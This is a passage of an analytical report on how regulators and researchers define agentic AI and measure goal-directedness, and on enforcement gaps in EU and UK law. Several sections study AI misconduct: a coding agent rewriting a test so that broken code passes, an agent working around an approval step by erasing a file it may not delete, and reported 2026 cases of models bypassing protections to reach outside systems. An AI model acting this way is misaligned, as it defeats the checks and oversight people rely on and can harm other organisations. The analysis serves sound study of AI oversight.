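A coding agent sees the result of each command, so it can discover that a command has stopped working and try another. Switching commands counts as a change of policy only if the policy includes what the agent has learned in its context. On a stricter reading, a model with frozen weights never changes its policy, and all five systems fail the test. The chat assistant learns about the effects of its answers only if the user reports them. An experimenter could tell it that the user will do the opposite of whatever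 it recommends, and see whether the recommendation changes.

On **MEG**, the thermostat gets the maximum score of 0.69 per reading because it makes the best choice every time. This assumes that its goal is to keep the room near the set point and that its decision is whether to switch the heating on. A refund workflow that decides correctly in 95% of cases scores about 0.49 per case for the goal of refunding the customers who qualify. Nobody has calculated MEG for a coding agent like the ones here. The score for repairing a failing test is probably high, because very few sequences of random commands would do it. For the chat assistant, the tester has to choose an effect of its text as the target, such as whether the user's problem gets solved, because the text itself would reveal little.

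**OpenAI's components.** The thermostat and the workflow run without help, but they pursue simple goals in narrow settings and don't adapt well to unexpected events. The chat assistant handles a wide range of requests but leaves the user to carry out its suggestions. The unsupervised coding agent ranks high on every component. The supervised one ranks lower only on independent execution, and even that is debatable, because Shavit and colleagues define the component by what a system *can* do with limited supervision, and a developer might be able to turn off the approvals with one setting.

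The thermostat falls outside the AI Act's definition because a person wrote its only rule. The other four systems contain a learned model and produce outputs that nobody specified exactly.

None of the five systems meets the multi-agent definition, because none contains several agents. The EDPS allows agentic AI to range from needing some user input to being fully autonomous, so needing approvals wouldn't by itself exclude a system.

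**Planning definition.** IMDA separates agents from simpler language-model applications, which have a model, instructions and sometimes memory. Agents also have planning, tools and protocols for communicating with other systems. The chat assistant is one of the simpler applications. It can write a plan but can't carry it out. The refund workflow takes several steps, but its developers planned them. The verdict on the workflow is only "probably not" because IMDA's wording is loose, and IMDA says in its May version that most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The thermostat fails because it doesn't plan. Its fixed rule alone wouldn't exclude it, since IMDA accepts that some agents follow rules.

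### Two formal tests, two answers about the thermostat

The biggest disagreement about the thermostat is between the two formal tests. MEG gives it the highest possible score for each decision, while the causal test doesn't count it as an agent.

Rewiring the heater so that it cools the room shows why MEG and the causal test differ. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which is now the worst choice for keeping the room near the set point. MEG scores the worst policy as highly as the best, so the thermostat still gets 0.69 per reading, while the signed version of MEG falls to −0.69. The thermostat fails the causal test because its rule stayed the same when the heater's effect changed.

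MEG therefore measures only how well a goal fits a system's behaviour under the observed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its usual behaviour, but they leave that to future work.

A high MEG score is also weak evidence that a system is sophisticated. A thermostat that takes 100 readings can score 69, while a coding agent that issues ten commands, each chosen from 50 options, can score at most 39.

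### Supervision and goals

The two coding agents differ only in whether a developer approves each command. They rank differently on OpenAI's components but have the same result in each of the other five columns.

MEG shows why approval need not affect how goal-directed an agent appears. Suppose the agent proposes a single command $d$ in situation $s$, and the developer approves it with probability $r$, whatever the command is. Let $u(d,s)$ be the value of the result if the command runs and $u_0$ the value if it doesn't. The expected value of proposing $d$ is then

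$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s] = r\,u(d,s) + (1-r)\,u_0$$

Lowering the approval rate $r$ shrinks the differences in expected utility between commands but keeps their proportions. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change MEG, so an agent that makes the same proposals gets the same score whether the developer approves all of them or one in ten. If the developer approves none, the score drops to 0 because the agent's proposals no longer affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from the properties they prove. The score may not stay the same if the developer refuses only harmful commands, because a harmful proposal then reduces expected utility less than it otherwise would.

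Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a human can override a reinforcement-learning agent's actions. Their procedure still identifies the agent's choices as decisions and its reward as a utility. It also finds that the agent's policy responds to how the human overrides its actions, because an agent that ignored the overrides would generally do worse.

Requiring approval can change what an agent does without changing its goals. If a coding agent learned that its developer refuses every command to delete a file, it might erase the file's contents instead. An assessor who treated the approval step as proof that the agent had no goals of its own would miss this workaround.

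The causal test has its own problem with supervised agents, because its algorithm merges decision-makers that share a utility. If the developer and the coding agent share the goal of passing a software test, the algorithm may report one agent that includes the developer. Kenton and colleagues describe this kind of result as a mistake and hope to correct it.

### Competence and goals

A thermostat works well under normal conditions, but it fails the causal test because it would not change its behaviour if the consequences of that behaviour changed. A clumsy system that did adapt in this way could pass, although the theorem behind the test guarantees a correct result only for ideal agents.

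OpenAI's components depend much more on success. Suppose a coding agent chooses sensible edits, but its faulty editing tool saves every change in the wrong folder, so the program is never repaired. The agent ranks low on OpenAI's scale because its ability to achieve goals is poor, though many people would say that it was trying to repair the program.

MEG doesn't entirely separate trying from succeeding either. If another tool would have worked, choosing the faulty one doesn't help the agent reach its goal, so the agent's score for repairing the program could be low. The causal test depends on whether the agent adapts to the effects of its actions, for example by noticing the missing changes and switching tools instead of repeating the same edit.

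### Tools and the number of agents

The EDPS and IMDA definitions depend partly on how developers built a system, so an assessor can list its tools or count its agents without watching it run. Formal tests depend on how the system behaves. Tools affect their results indirectly, by determining which outcomes the system can influence. If someone disconnected the coding agent's shell, its MEG for repairing the program would be 0, even though the model was the same.

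The definitions and the formal tests can disagree about how many agents a system contains. In an EDPS example, four agents work together on a medical diagnosis. They might count as only one agent under the causal test, because all four could share the goal of a correct diagnosis.

The formal test can also find two agents in what looks like one. Kenton and colleagues examine actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design in which the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. This system can be correctly modeled in two ways. A detailed model contains two agents with different utilities: the critic's depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's depends on how highly the critic rates the chosen action. A simpler model leaves out the critic's predictions and contains one agent, whose utility is the reward.

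A third description, which treats only the critic as an agent, is seriously misleading. The critic gains only from accurate predictions, so the whole system appears to have no incentive to influence its surroundings, when it is trying to influence both them and its reward. For safety, whether the model captures what the parts achieve together matters more than whether it contains one agent or two.

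### The deployed system and the process behind it

All five systems would probably pass the causal test if the assessor included the process that produced them. The company that wrote the refund workflow, for example, would rewrite it if the payment system changed.

Kenton and colleagues argue that this wider unit is often the right one for detecting goal-directed behaviour. Most governance definitions instead describe the product in use, including its tools and any approval step. A company that deploys a coding agent can usually provide evidence about those, but it may know nothing about what the model's developer rewarded in training, so only the developer could supply much of the evidence for the wider assessment.

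The causal test also depends on which variables the assessor includes. Suppose a manager sets the price limit below which the refund workflow pays automatically. If the assessor's model includes the limit but leaves out the manager's choice, the test can label the limit as a decision. The software would then seem to be making a decision that the manager made. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "decision" have meaning only relative to the chosen variables.

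### Goals that nobody set

Most governance documents assume that a person gives the agent its goal. IMDA refers to a "user-defined goal", and Shavit and colleagues generally picture systems that pursue goals set by humans. The AI Act is broader because it includes implicit objectives. The law firm Linklaters' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, *AI know it when AI see it*, explains that a system's objectives are internal to it and differ from its intended purpose, which concerns how people are meant to use it.

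Formal tests can look for a goal that appears in neither the instructions nor the intended purpose. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. MEG can search over many possible goals for the one that best predicts the recommendations.

Kenton and colleagues use a recommender to show how such a goal can escape notice. A 2021 safety proposal aimed to remove a recommender's incentive to push people towards extreme views, which might make their clicks easier to predict. The recommender would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks, so in theory it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But developers often train such user models on past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the model's predictions would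 change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a recommender whose user model was trained this way could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

A similar question arises when a coding agent rewrites a test so that a broken program passes, because the agent may have been aiming only for a passing test. Suppose it can repair the program, rewrite the test, or do nothing. Choosing at random gives each option a probability of one third. The table shows the signed MEG score for each goal.

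| What the agent always does | Goal: the program works | Goal: the test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Rewrites the test | −0.41 | 0.41 |

The goal of a passing test can't predict which of the two successful options the agent will choose, so it scores 0.41 in both rows. The goal of a working program predicts the repair exactly and scores 1.10, but its score is negative when the agent rewrites the test, because the program never works. The unsigned version would give both goals 0.41 in the bottom row, so it couldn't distinguish them.

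The distinction also disappears if the agent cannot change the test. Repairing the program is then the only way to achieve either goal, so both goals get the same score. A company that tested its agent only on such tasks would have no evidence about which goal the agent was pursuing.

Searching for an unknown goal can also mistake a means for an end. In the bottom row, the highest-scoring goal would be "the test file changes", because it predicts the agent's choice exactly, but the change is probably only a means to a passing test. The causal test handles this better because it includes a check that separates means from ends. An experimenter could arrange for changes to the test file to have no effect on whether the test passes. If the agent then stopped changing the file, that would suggest it had never wanted the change for its own sake.

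### Osmond and Jego's four errors

Osmond and Jego blame most of the problems with existing definitions on their authors' misunderstanding of the technology. In their survey, they conclude that none of the eleven frameworks describes agentic AI precisely enough. They identify four recurring errors:

- attributing human thought to software
- confusing agentic AI with systems of several agents
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree
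- describing stored text as learning or memory

The eleven frameworks are an uneven sample. They include the binding AI Act and several kinds of government guidance, but also an academic working paper on treaty-following AI and a private bank's press release about a tool that writes reports on where clients' wealth came from. An error in that press release is weak evidence about how regulators write definitions.

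Osmond and Jego base their standard for accuracy on documentation from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. From this they take the execution loop and access to tools as the marks of an agent. They don't use a formal criterion, and a system with a loop could still fail one. A program that runs a model in a loop but ignores the result of every command would have the right structure, but it wouldn't adapt to the effects of its actions.

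They are right that the number of agents is a poor test. Every system in the table has "No" in the multi-agent column, so the EDPS definition can't distinguish a thermostat from a coding agent that works unsupervised. But calling the definition "technically inaccurate" goes too far, because the EDPS chose to reserve a term for one kind of system, and that choice can be unhelpful without being false.

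Their charge of anthropomorphism is less convincing. They think the EDPS treats software as a sentient employee when it warns that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". The warning doesn't require sentience. If a company gives a coding agent access to customer records to repair a database, and the agent copies some of them into a test file, it has used the data in a way nobody intended, whether or not it deliberated. The formal tests likewise attribute goals to systems without assuming consciousness.

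Osmond and Jego reply that the system prompt and tool permissions strictly limit what an agent can do, so any misuse is the developer's failure. Tool permissions can set strict limits, but prompts are less dependable. Osmond and Jego themselves object, when discussing the treaty-following system, that "prompt engineering" isn't a structural constraint, so they can't also count the system prompt as a strict limit.

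Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy is the shift from a single output to a loop, but they also define it as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and an action. A coding agent that runs in a loop but needs human confirmation before every command is autonomous under the first definition but not the second. If the developer required confirmation for only one command in ten, the agent would be autonomous most of the time under the second definition, so its autonomy would be a matter of degree.

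Their proposed definition of agentic AI also requires "minimal human intervention", so it would probably include the coding agent when it runs without approvals and exclude the same agent when it needs them. It would probably also exclude the refund workflow, even though the workflow can pay out money, because the definition requires a system to do its own planning and the workflow's developers fixed its steps. MEG provides further evidence that autonomy comes in degrees, but this evidence is indirect because MEG measures goal-directedness, not autonomy.

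Osmond and Jego have a stronger case on learning and memory. They object to guidance from New South Wales that describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Most deployed agents use models with fixed weights, so a strict reader could conclude that many coding agents aren't agents. Osmond and Jego also claim that when an agent appears to learn, "the system has not changed at all". That is true of the model's weights, but elsewhere they insist that agency belongs to the whole system, and a system that stores notes and feeds them into later prompts has changed. The effect can be large. In a study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, records of earlier attempts helped a small model succeed far more often. Under the causal test, adaptation through stored text may be what makes a system an agent.

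Their own definition also uses much of the vocabulary they criticise. It describes a system that pursues goals by "perceiving context" and "planning" while "adapting its behaviour".

#### The "Level 4 or 5" threshold

Osmond and Jego also accuse regulators of defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems", which they say creates a safe harbour for agents at Level 3. They cite no source for this, and numbered levels don't appear in any of the eleven definitions they quote, in the EDPS chapter, or in the AI Act's definition of an AI system. ISO/IEC 22989 has numbered levels of automation, but it isn't in the survey, and the levels don't determine what counts as an agent.

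The accusation may be a loose description of the EDPS definition. Osmond and Jego's Level 3 agent uses a single model and has no persistence, while the EDPS definition requires several agents and a persistent memory. If so, they have identified a real gap in one definition, but not a threshold that regulators share. They also use numbered levels, which is odd because they deny that autonomy comes in levels.

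#### The wrong Singapore framework

Osmond and Jego judge Singapore by its general AI framework from 2020, which doesn't define agentic AI. Their paper is dated 31 March 2026, more than two months after IMDA published its framework for agents. The newer framework defines agentic AI and covers an agent's instructions, its tools, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect other systems. These are largely the engineering decisions that Osmond and Jego say regulators overlook.

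The omission also weakens their explanation for the errors. They argue that people without technical expertise wrote the frameworks, with no meaningful help from computer scientists, but offer no evidence about who the drafters were. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from Anthropic's guide for developers. The EDPS says that subject-matter experts write its trend reports and that technology specialists help review them. The EDPS's multi-agent definition may still be poor, but a lack of technical advice doesn't seem to be the reason.

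## What gaps in enforcement follow?

A vague definition of a term such as "agentic", "autonomy" or "provider" causes enforcement problems only when a contract, statute or regulator assigns duties based on that term.

If lawmakers adopted a perfect definition of "AI agent", some of these gaps would close. In other cases, an authority would know that it was dealing with an agent, but still wouldn't know who was responsible for it or how to prove what it had done.

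| Gap | Duty at stake | What is unclear | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Supplying or testing an "agentic" product | Which products the word covers | Definition |
| Several agents | Any duty limited to "agentic AI" in the EDPS or OECD sense | Why a single capable agent should escape it | Definition |
| Thresholds | Human oversight in proportion to autonomy | How much autonomy calls for how much oversight | Partly definition, mostly evidence |
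| Purpose | EU requirements for high-risk systems | Whether a step that the agent chose can make it high-risk | Responsibility |
| Added tools | The provider's duties under the AI Act | Who the provider is after the change | Responsibility |
| Change in use | Keeping a high-risk system within what its provider assessed | Whether its behaviour has changed enough to need a new assessment | Evidence |

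### Labels that suppliers can choose

*Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the labelling problem in US defence procurement. A supplier must deliver what the contract describes, so if the contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without operational details, very different products can satisfy it. The buyer may pay for a system that plans and acts but receive a "glorified chatbot", or receive a system with more autonomy than it realised. A supplier can also avoid scrutiny by marketing a powerful system with many tools as a simple assistant.

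CSIS compared how leading companies describe agents, using seven features that include planning, memory and reliance on a language model. Autonomy was the only feature all the companies required, and they disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to count a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. A supplier could therefore find a reputable definition to support saying that its chatbot is or is not an agent.

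Suppose an army logistics office asks for an "agentic" tool to reorder spare parts. One bidder offers a system in which a model sorts requests and fixed code places the orders. Another offers a system whose model chooses the suppliers, quantities and transport. Both bids meet the description, and the official planning the safety tests has no reason under the contract to treat them differently.

CSIS doesn't name a contract in which this happened. It writes that procurement documents "may increasingly" use such language, so the risk is plausible but not documented. Its proposed remedy is also the best argument against its claim that governments need to define agentic AI. Under the proposal, suppliers would fill in a "capability sheet" stating where the system fits into the organisation's decisions, what it can start without approval and who answers for its actions. The amount of testing would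 depend on those answers. The logistics office could compare the two bids this way, or require approval for any order above a set price, without deciding whether either product was an agent.

Rules against misleading sales also apply whatever a product is called. *When AI Acts*, an article from the UK's Society for Computers and Law, reports that the CMA warns businesses not to overstate the role of AI in a service or misrepresent what an agent can and can't do. These rules help less when a supplier understates its product. If the documentation accurately lists everything an "assistant" can do, the modest name may mislead a careless buyer without being false.

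### Definitions that require several agents

No binding law uses the OECD's or the EDPS's definition of agentic AI, so no one has yet avoided a legal duty because of either. But an organisation could create a gap by copying one of them into its own rules. Suppose a hospital requires a security review before staff deploy "agentic AI" and defines the term as the EDPS does. Staff would need a review to deploy four coordinated agents that suggest diagnoses, but not to deploy a single agent with access to every patient's records and an email account, which could do more damage.

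Careful readers can also draw different definitions from the same source. Nannini and colleagues cite the EDPS report but describe an agent as one AI system that performs sequences of actions across tools and data sources. A hospital that relied on their summary would review the single agent.

Some duties do need a category for systems of several agents, and rules about the following problems should apply to such systems. Nannini and colleagues describe attacks that spread from one agent to another and coordinated attacks in which each agent's part looks harmless. They also find a gap in the international standard for assessing an AI system's impact on people. If a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents, its assessment may omit the people those agents affect. The number of agents is irrelevant to a rule about access to patient records, so the drafter can close the enforcement gap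 there by leaving the number out of the rule.

### Degrees without a cut-off

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The Act has no scale for autonomy and does not specify the level at which a particular measure becomes necessary. By contrast, an authority applying the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models has to show that a model's computation exceeded a specified amount.

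For example, an agent might rank job applicants and reject those at the bottom, while a recruiter approves the rejections in batches of 200 with one click per batch. The authority might think this is too little oversight for such an autonomous system. The provider could reply that a person approves every rejection, which would put the agent at the lowest level of IMDA's scale. There is no cut-off that the authority could use to refute this.

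However, the authority has to show only that the recruiter couldn't realistically catch a wrongful rejection, not that the agent has a particular degree of autonomy. Courts often apply standards without numbers, such as "reasonable care". Monitoring reviewers, as IMDA suggests, would provide evidence of this. Nannini and colleagues add that the oversight a system needs depends on the provider's own risk assessment. If an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough. The provider should therefore already have written down why it considered one click sufficient.

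The gap would be more serious if a law applied only to "highly agentic" systems, as measured by something like OpenAI's four components. The authority would then have to prove that a system qualified before it could enforce any duty. The AI Act avoids this problem because it classifies the recruitment agent as high-risk by its use, and the agent's level of autonomy matters only later.

### A purpose that nobody chose

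Outside regulated products such as medical devices, high-risk status under the AI Act depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in material such as instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider whose system screens job applicants must meet all the high-risk requirements, including risk management, logging and human oversight. If the provider sold the same model and tools for summarising meeting notes, it would have only transparency duties.

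This arrangement assumes that a person chooses what the system is used for. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that an agent's user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, a freedom they call "solution autonomy". An agent pursuing an ordinary goal can therefore choose a means that the Act lists as a high-risk use.

For example, a company sells an office agent for managing email and calendars. A manager asks it to fill ten interview slots, and 300 people have applied. The agent reads the applications, ranks the applicants and invites the top ten. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, but neither the provider nor the manager specified that use.

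Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent is high-risk if it schedules interviews based on applicants' attributes, regardless of how its provider describes the technology. This argument is convincing for a product sold for recruitment, but it is harder to apply to the office agent, because neither the provider's documents nor the manager's request mentioned ranking anyone.

The best reply is that providers can anticipate such uses. Nannini and colleagues advise companies with general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude uses such as hiring, both in the contract and through technical limits, or to design the product for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. A company that does neither may take on a high-risk provider's duties when a customer puts its platform to a high-risk use.

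A weakness of this reply is that the Act's duty to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it can't by itself make the office agent high-risk. A definition of "agent" wouldn't help either, since everyone involved would agree that the product is one. The law needs to state clearly who is responsible for a use that the agent selected, and the authority needs a log showing that the agent ranked the applicants.

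A similar difficulty arises in UK data protection law, which requires organisations to specify what they use personal data for. According to SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, one risk the regulator identified is that organisations will define these purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks.

### When a deployer adds tools

The provider of a high-risk system has more duties than the deployer, the organisation that uses it, but these roles can change after a sale. Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

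- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan for it in that assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

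The table applies these rules to three companies that each bought an AI assistant. The results are inferences from the Act's wording as Nannini and colleagues explain it.

| What the company does | Technical change | Result under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a general assistant a loop and access to payments so that it can issue refunds | Large | No change of role, because ordinary refunds aren't a high-risk use |
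| Uses a general assistant to score job applicants | None | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Gives a high-risk recruitment assistant a loop and an email account so that it can reject applicants itself | Large | The company becomes the provider if the original assessment didn't foresee this and the change affects compliance |

The company in the top row turned a text generator into an agent that can spend money, yet Article 25 doesn't transfer any duties to the company. It may still count as the provider of a new system for other purposes, such as disclosing that customers are dealing with AI. The company in the middle row made no technical changes but took on the full set of high-risk duties. The company in the bottom row can't work out its position without knowing what the original assessment covered, and it may never have seen that assessment.

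The rules for models also give little weight to added tools. According to Nannini and colleagues, Commission guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as a provider of that model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Adding a loop and tools requires no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and critics say the threshold covers some companies it shouldn't and misses others it should cover.

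Defining agents wouldn't solve this problem, because knowledge and control are spread across several companies. Reed and colleagues explain that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model may have less technical skill, while the final user understands the task but may not know how the model tends to fail. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, and some risks appear only when different suppliers' technologies interact.

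Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give suppliers a share of responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would increase the responsibilities of suppliers like Microsoft. The AI Act already does part of what Reed and colleagues propose. The provider of a high-risk agent built on another company's model must obtain the model's documentation and take its known limitations into account.

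Data protection law divides responsibility between controllers and processors. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes a "controller" as the organisation with overall control over the purposes and means of using personal data, and a "processor" as acting on a controller's behalf. These roles are harder to identify when an agent chooses its own means, and SCL reports that the ICO counts this difficulty among the risks of agentic AI.

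Another option is to name the responsible party in advance. Reed and colleagues cite the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. The Model Law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. In OpenAI's example, an assistant buys a plane ticket instead of cheesecake ingredients. Under the Model Law, the user would probably have to pay for the ticket, and a court wouldn't need to decide whether the assistant was an agent.

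### When an agent's behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone modifying the product. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can happen to a high-risk agent:

- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses among documented tools, learns from its context within a session or looks up documents. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it isn't a substantial modification.
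- **Continuous learning.** The agent's weights change as it learns from users' data. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory across sessions that gradually changes what it does. This is the hardest case, because there may be no single moment at which the system became different.

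Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on its past decisions. Over six months, recruiters overrule some of its choices, and it starts to rank applicants with career breaks lower. Its weights haven't changed and nobody has released an update. The new rankings might reflect the notes, or they might be ordinary variation between runs. To find out, the provider could test the agent on the same applications with its January notes and settings, then with its June ones. If nobody saved the January notes and settings, the provider can't make that comparison or trace the drift.

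EU product law is designed for changes that are easier to identify. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's manual on product rules, a software change creates a new product if three conditions hold. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. It must create a different hazard or increase the risk. Someone must then sell the changed product or put it into use. The recruitment agent may meet the first two conditions, but it is unclear whether it meets the third, because the same copy has been running all along. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

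They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements. The provider must show that oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring remain adequate while the system is in use, which requires knowing whether the system still behaves as it did when assessed. If the drift is untraceable, the provider can't know this.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, which isn't high-risk, or an agent whose changes the provider can trace. Nannini and colleagues suggest saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, monitoring its behaviour against a baseline, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set limit. They also warn that no validated methods for measuring such drift in systems of several agents have yet been published, so some providers may struggle to choose a baseline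 or a limit.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, so the conclusion will have no legal effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

Once the requirements apply, missing evidence should be a bigger problem for the provider than for the authority. An authority wouldn't have to prove that the recruitment agent had drifted, because a provider that couldn't monitor the agent properly would already be in breach. Authorities can demand documentation and source code, but they can't learn from the code what was in the agent's notes in January.

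### Did a missing definition hinder anyone in 2026?

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. WDEZ, a US radio station, reported soon afterwards that EU regulators were in talks with two of the companies and that the ICO was monitoring developments.

On 8 October, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries about recent testing and deployment of agents. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

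The ICO didn't need a legal definition of agentic AI to make these enquiries, and made them without one, because data protection law applies to the use of personal data. If an agent copies customer records from another company's server, the ICO can ask whose data it took, which organisation was responsible and what safeguards that organisation had. It could ask the same questions if an employee or a simple script had copied the records. The ICO also chose which model developers to supervise without classifying their products as agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO considered each developer's risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data.

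The strongest argument against making a definition a priority is that laws usually apply to actions and harms, such as taking data, misleading a customer or giving unauthorised financial advice, and a company can't escape them by disputing what an agent is. For example, the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation had already applied to agents for eight months by October 2025. *Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view* (Zhang and Maharjan, 2026) reviewed 24 EU documents from 2024 and 2025 and found no formal mention of agentic AI before that month.

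The UK case is only partial support, because the enquiries show that the ICO could start asking questions, but not that it could prove a breach. The ICO's immediate needs seem practical. MLex's *UK data watchdog to use new powers to prevent AI data protection* reports a senior official's view that new powers to demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses will help the ICO regulate AI companies. On the day it announced the enquiries, the ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents.

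Laws about actions and harms can still leave a gap in responsibility. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failures depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. A company could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The 2026 disclosures weaken that argument, since any developer that runs similar tests now knows that a model may leave its test environment. A company could still make the argument about behaviour that nobody has seen before.

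A legal category did obstruct a different UK regulator, the communications regulator Ofcom. *X marks the spot*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised AI-generated images but not xAI, the company that built the tool. The Online Safety Act covers only certain kinds of service, and some chatbots are not among them. The ICO, however, opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok, under data protection law, which depends on the use of personal data rather than the type of service. A definition of "agent" would have helped Ofcom only if Parliament had also added agents to the list of regulated services.

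In other cases, there is no duty to enforce. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may be neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require the provider of such an agent to protect it against attacks, but no general EU law requires the provider to show in advance that the agent won't harm people in normal use. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake could fall into this gap. Lawmakers would have to create a safety duty to close the gap, and that duty could apply to any software able to delete files.

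## Could a regulator use a formal test instead?

A formal test could help a regulator investigate a particular system, but it would be a poor way to decide which products a law covers. Testing requires access to the system, experiments on it and a list of goals it might have, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of products. Some researchers also object in principle because they think the result depends on choices the tester makes beforehand.

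### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

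The easiest case to see is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, an observer of a learning algorithm built on a neural network could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

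To be the source of an action, a system must produce the action itself and not just be moved by something else. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't. Stating the difference precisely requires a causal model, and Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which reasonable set of variables is chosen for the model.

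Goals are even harder to identify. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out empty ones, and different principles can lead to different verdicts.

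Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives a different output for each input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The same choice determines whether a language model with frozen weights can pass the causal test.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They make a good case that a tester has to choose a frame, but their examples don't establish their much stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will evade a permission check has an obvious reason to include that check among the variables. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive power as one possible principle.

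The 2009 conditions were already controversial. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), McGregor objected in 2016 that they were hard to express mathematically, and proposed interpreting systems from the outside using Dennett's intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues, among others, later modelled agents from the outside. Formal tests therefore became possible partly because researchers accepted a role for the observer.

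### How finely should a tester describe a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about goals alone. They argue that a measure like MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that this fit is not an objective property of the system. Much of their argument concerns how specifically a tester describes the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want to eat that piece, to eat any piece, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

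The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses among eight suppliers and always buys from the cheapest. That supplier is also one of four on the company's approved list, and it isn't the one supplier under sanctions. If $k$ of the eight suppliers satisfy a candidate goal equally well, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of $\log(8/k)$ for each purchase:

| Candidate goal | Suppliers that satisfy it | MEG |
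|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supplier under sanctions | 7 | 0.13 |
| Buy from an approved supplier | 4 | 0.69 |
| Buy from the cheapest supplier | 1 | 2.08 |

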